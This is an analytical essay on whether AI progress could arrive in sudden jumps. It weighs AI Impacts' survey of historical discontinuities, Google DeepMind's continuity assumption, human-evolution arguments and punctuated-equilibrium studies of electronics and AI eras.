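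AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the size of a jump as the number of years of earlier progress it equals. The method first classifies the past trend as linear or exponential and calculates its average rate. It then divides the new gain by that rate and subtracts the years since the last data point. If a century's worth of progress arrives at once after a century without any, the result is zero. A jump counts as a discontinuity if it reaches ten years, and as a large one if it reaches a hundred.

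Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, provide a worked example. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record is 35 kelvin in 1986 and 93 kelvin in 1987, after decades in which it had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year. The jump is therefore

(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

From 1986 onwards, the record rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year. At that rate, the same jump equals only about nine years of progress, too few for it to count. The later average includes the jump, and nobody could have known that average in 1987, so AI Impacts was right to use the earlier rate. But the 140-year figure partly reflects how slow progress had been before the jump.

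In total, the researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Many of these were departures from trends too sparse or irregular to extrapolate with confidence, and the researchers judged only 20 to be clear departures. Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
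| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
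| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

### Why the same event can be a jump or not

Several of these jumps depend on the choice of measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace (2020) calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, so the 2,085-year jump exists only for shorter messages.

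Nuclear weapons are the largest case, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, excluding development, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. On these rough figures, nuclear weapons brought no progress in explosive power per dollar. In the online discussion *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a commenter objects to choosing the measure and the time window to fit a narrative about technological history. The objection is fair, but it applies to people who want to find a jump as well as to those who want to explain one away. The useful measure depends on the decision, since a general working out what one aircraft can destroy needs energy by weight, while a treasury needs cost.

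How far a technology appears to jump ahead of its trend also depends on the assumed shape of that trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing hyperbolically, which is faster than any exponential, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that trend.

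Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can cause a sudden jump when it passes a threshold. The first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes became faster every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, planes were about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone could have seen the jump coming by following the range and speed of planes, but not by following only Atlantic crossing times. An AI system that improves steadily at planning but cannot yet recover from its own mistakes might produce a similar surprise once it can.

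### Turning the survey into a base rate

About a third of the 38 trends contained at least one clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress. The researchers were looking for jumps, so they treat this as a loose upper limit for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI with abilities as general as a person's) describes the base rate as "extremely low". After completing the survey, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

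Even setting aside the selection problem, the survey supports very different forecasts depending on whether jumps are counted by year or by data point. Trends averaged 0.001 clear, century-long jumps a year, which implies about a 1% chance of one over ten years. But such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. The ECI had about four new record holders a year between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025, a rate that would produce forty more in ten years. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one would be 43%. Counting by year makes jumps look much rarer because old trends have long periods with few observations.

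A more basic problem is that AI changes too fast for these units. At one doubling every 3.6 months, ten years of progress in time horizons is 33 doublings, or a ten-billion-fold increase. No model will make that leap in one release, and worries about takeoff don't depend on one. AI Impacts would not count a jump equal to one year of progress, even though it would multiply the time horizon by ten and eliminate all eleven months of warning in the earlier example.

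The survey's two AI trends illustrate this. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. The best chess program of 2008 was four years ahead of a much longer one. Grace correctly reports no ten-year discontinuity in either trend, but four years is a long time in current AI.

### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

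In 2025 Google DeepMind cited the survey to support an assumption behind its safety planning, that general AI ability will rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. The company reasoned that when many people work hard to improve something, the work divides into many smaller problems, and solving one rarely transforms the whole because the others still hold it back. It took the survey as evidence that large jumps are rare in such fields.

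The survey gives this argument some support. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, while the other trends averaged 0.7. People seldom build ships just to make them large, so size can jump when someone decides to pay for it. But Grace lists the effect of concentrated effort among the questions the researchers had not yet answered.

The survey also measures jumps against calendar time, whereas Google DeepMind's assumption is about jumps relative to the resources invested. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Relative to spending, the 1945 jump may have been much smaller than 7,000 years of progress. If AI systems suddenly supply much more research effort, AI ability could likewise rise smoothly relative to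 effort but jump in calendar time, a possibility that Google DeepMind accepts.

A new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different way of building AI, might not behave like progress within the present one. Google DeepMind concedes this and says it would have to rethink its approach if a new paradigm appeared. In other fields, many of the largest jumps came from new kinds of technology. Telegraph cables and planes overtook ships, missiles overtook planes, nuclear explosives overtook chemical ones, and a ceramic overtook metal alloys. A forecaster who expects a new paradigm should therefore assume a higher rate of large jumps than the average for all years. It is unclear how much higher, because nobody has counted the new technologies that caused no jump. Penicillin, for instance, caused no jump in progress at reducing American deaths from syphilis.

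Jumps may also be an early sign of faster progress. The pace changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The *Great Eastern* is a counterexample, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

### Twenty-nine capabilities in electronics

Electronic components allow a comparison across many histories recorded in the same way. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) analysed about 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they calculated the 99th percentile of performance each year and defined the frontier as the best of these values so far. They counted an advance when the frontier improved by more than about 26% between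 one usable year and the next, and treated advances in consecutive years as one episode.

Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total improvement. M'Hamdi and Jeong describe this as punctuated change.

Chance alone could produce much of this pattern. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's wider set of 204 capabilities, an advance occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. If advances fell at random at that rate, 89% of episodes would last one year, because another advance would follow the next year only 11% of the time. The 29 capabilities may have advanced more often, so the comparison is rough, but 77.8% is not surprisingly high. The 79.3% figure has a similar weakness, since each period starts with a year chosen for its large gain. They say that establishing a mechanism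 would require comparing the results with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

Yearly data also cannot show what happened within a year. A chip that improved by 3% every month would gain 43% in a year, and the catalogue would record the same single advance if one product had brought the whole gain in a day. Some gains may span several years, because M'Hamdi and Jeong used only years with at least 40 products. The same method would be useless for AI time horizons, which grow by 26%, the threshold for an advance, about every five weeks. Every year would count as an advance, so the whole recent history would be a single episode.

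M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether the products on sale help predict the next advance. They compared a model that used only the frontier's own history with one that added twenty variables, such as the number of competing manufacturers and the movement of typical products. They trained both models on earlier years and tested them on later ones.

The extra variables made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. They also made the model overconfident, as advances it gave a 30% to 40% chance occurred only 10% of the time. This is evidence against assuming that more market data will reveal the next jump, although the data included no prices or sales figures. Most components on sale were far below the frontier, with a median of only 1.46% of products near it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to forecast the next frontier model from the many weaker models on the market, which might fail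 for the same reason.

### The rise of human intelligence

The argument from human evolution starts from the fact that our ancestors took only a few million years, a short time by evolutionary standards, to go from living much as chimpanzees do to building cities and studying physics. If modest changes to a brain produced so large a gain, a modest improvement to an AI system might do the same.

How abrupt human evolution looks depends on what is measured. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in volume over about three million years, a rate of 0.37 darwins. Most fossil measurements are lengths, and the equivalent rate for a length is 0.12 darwins, not much more than the 0.08 that Gingerich found typical of fossil animals over similar intervals. So the brain grew at a fairly ordinary rate. But there was an extraordinary change in what people could do, much of it in the last ten thousand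 years, when brains hardly changed.

Christiano replies in his essay on takeoff speeds that evolution was not steadily selecting for intelligence. It favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce in its present surroundings, and for most of history this was seldom the ability to do science or run an economy. Once selection began to favour such abilities, they improved quickly. He expects AI developers to find the intermediate steps that evolution did not select for. AI Impacts infers from this that a process aimed at human-like success from the start could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat less capable. It also suggests that humans may owe their success more to groups that share inventions through language than to superior individual minds.

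The blog post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* defends a weaker form of the original argument. Evolution works by small steps, so if ability still rose abruptly, a small change in design must at some point produce a large change in ability. AI developers might reach the same point. They also train on narrower substitutes for intelligence, such as test scores, rather than on intelligence itself. The post therefore counts human evolution as weak evidence for jumps. A commenter answers that if selection for intelligence began late, progress after that could have been fast but continuous, so human evolution is little evidence either way.

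The commenter's answer is more convincing, because we cannot tell a steep stretch of the landscape from a late start by looking at a single lineage. We also study this lineage only because it produced us. But Christiano's reply does not rule out late starts in AI, because developers change what they train for. For example, they began to reward reasoning models for correct final answers, and the ECI then rose faster. An ability that nobody has yet trained for directly could improve just as suddenly once somebody does.

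### Dividing AI history into eras

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) applies punctuated equilibrium to AI's own past, dividing the years since 1943 into five eras of relative stasis. The boundaries are the Dartmouth Conference of 1956, the collapse of expert systems around 1986, AlexNet in 2012, and the 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models. The paper divides the last era into four epochs, separated by GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Its abstract, however, presents the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a cheap, capable model in January 2025 as the latest such event.

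A list of important events does not show that little happened between them. Computer chess ratings, for example, rose from 1984 to 2018 without any jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, even across the era boundaries of 2012 and 2017. One smooth measure cannot refute the scheme, but steady progress within eras on most measures chosen in advance would be strong evidence against it.

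Baciak and colleagues propose a formal test. They treat the mix of AI systems in use as a probability distribution and calculate its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of use that goes to system i. Entropy is high when use is spread over many systems. In their test, a transition occurs when H rises faster than a critical rate. They leave the value of that rate to future work, so at present no data could fail the test.

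The formula also misses some obvious transitions. If two systems have 90% and 10% of the market and then swap places, H is 0.33 before and after. If ten systems share a market equally and then one takes 91% while the other nine keep 1% each, H falls from 2.3 to 0.5. The scheme should detect a takeover like this, but the test counts only rises in H.

They cite Epoch AI's April 2024 breakpoint as independent support. That analysis found a shift from a slower pace to a faster one rather than a leap after stasis, and its 90% interval for the date contains none of their boundaries. To make the scheme testable, they would have to fix the measure, the critical rate and the boundaries before looking at new data. The scheme would fail if fast changes in that data were as common within eras as at the boundaries between them.

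### Where the biological comparison breaks down

Paleontologists study bursts that ended long ago, so they can compare the length of a burst with the millions of years of stasis that followed. Malmgren and colleagues used such a ratio when they declined to call their foraminifera punctuated. Nobody can calculate that ratio for AI while the period of rapid change is still going on. AI Impacts' researchers had a similar difficulty even with finished histories, where they generally recognised a faster trend only at its third data point because one jump might be a fluke. A forecaster who waits for a third point during takeoff may have little time left to act on it.

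Unlike evolving species, AI developers also try to do well on the measures that forecasters watch. Heavy effort on a benchmark may make its scores rise more smoothly, as Google DeepMind's argument implies, but it can also make them a poorer guide to abilities that developers neglect. One of those abilities could then jump while the benchmark trend stays regular.

The last difference is that AI can speed up its own development, as in the feedback model, whereas a new species does not normally make the next one evolve faster. This also limits the comparison with other technologies, since better bridges do little to speed up research on bridges. AI Impacts answered that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become powerful enough to dominate, and asked for a strong reason to expect AI to be an exception. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is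 part of such a reason, but it covers one company over about a year. A survey of past inventions cannot show whether the loop will strengthen or stall.
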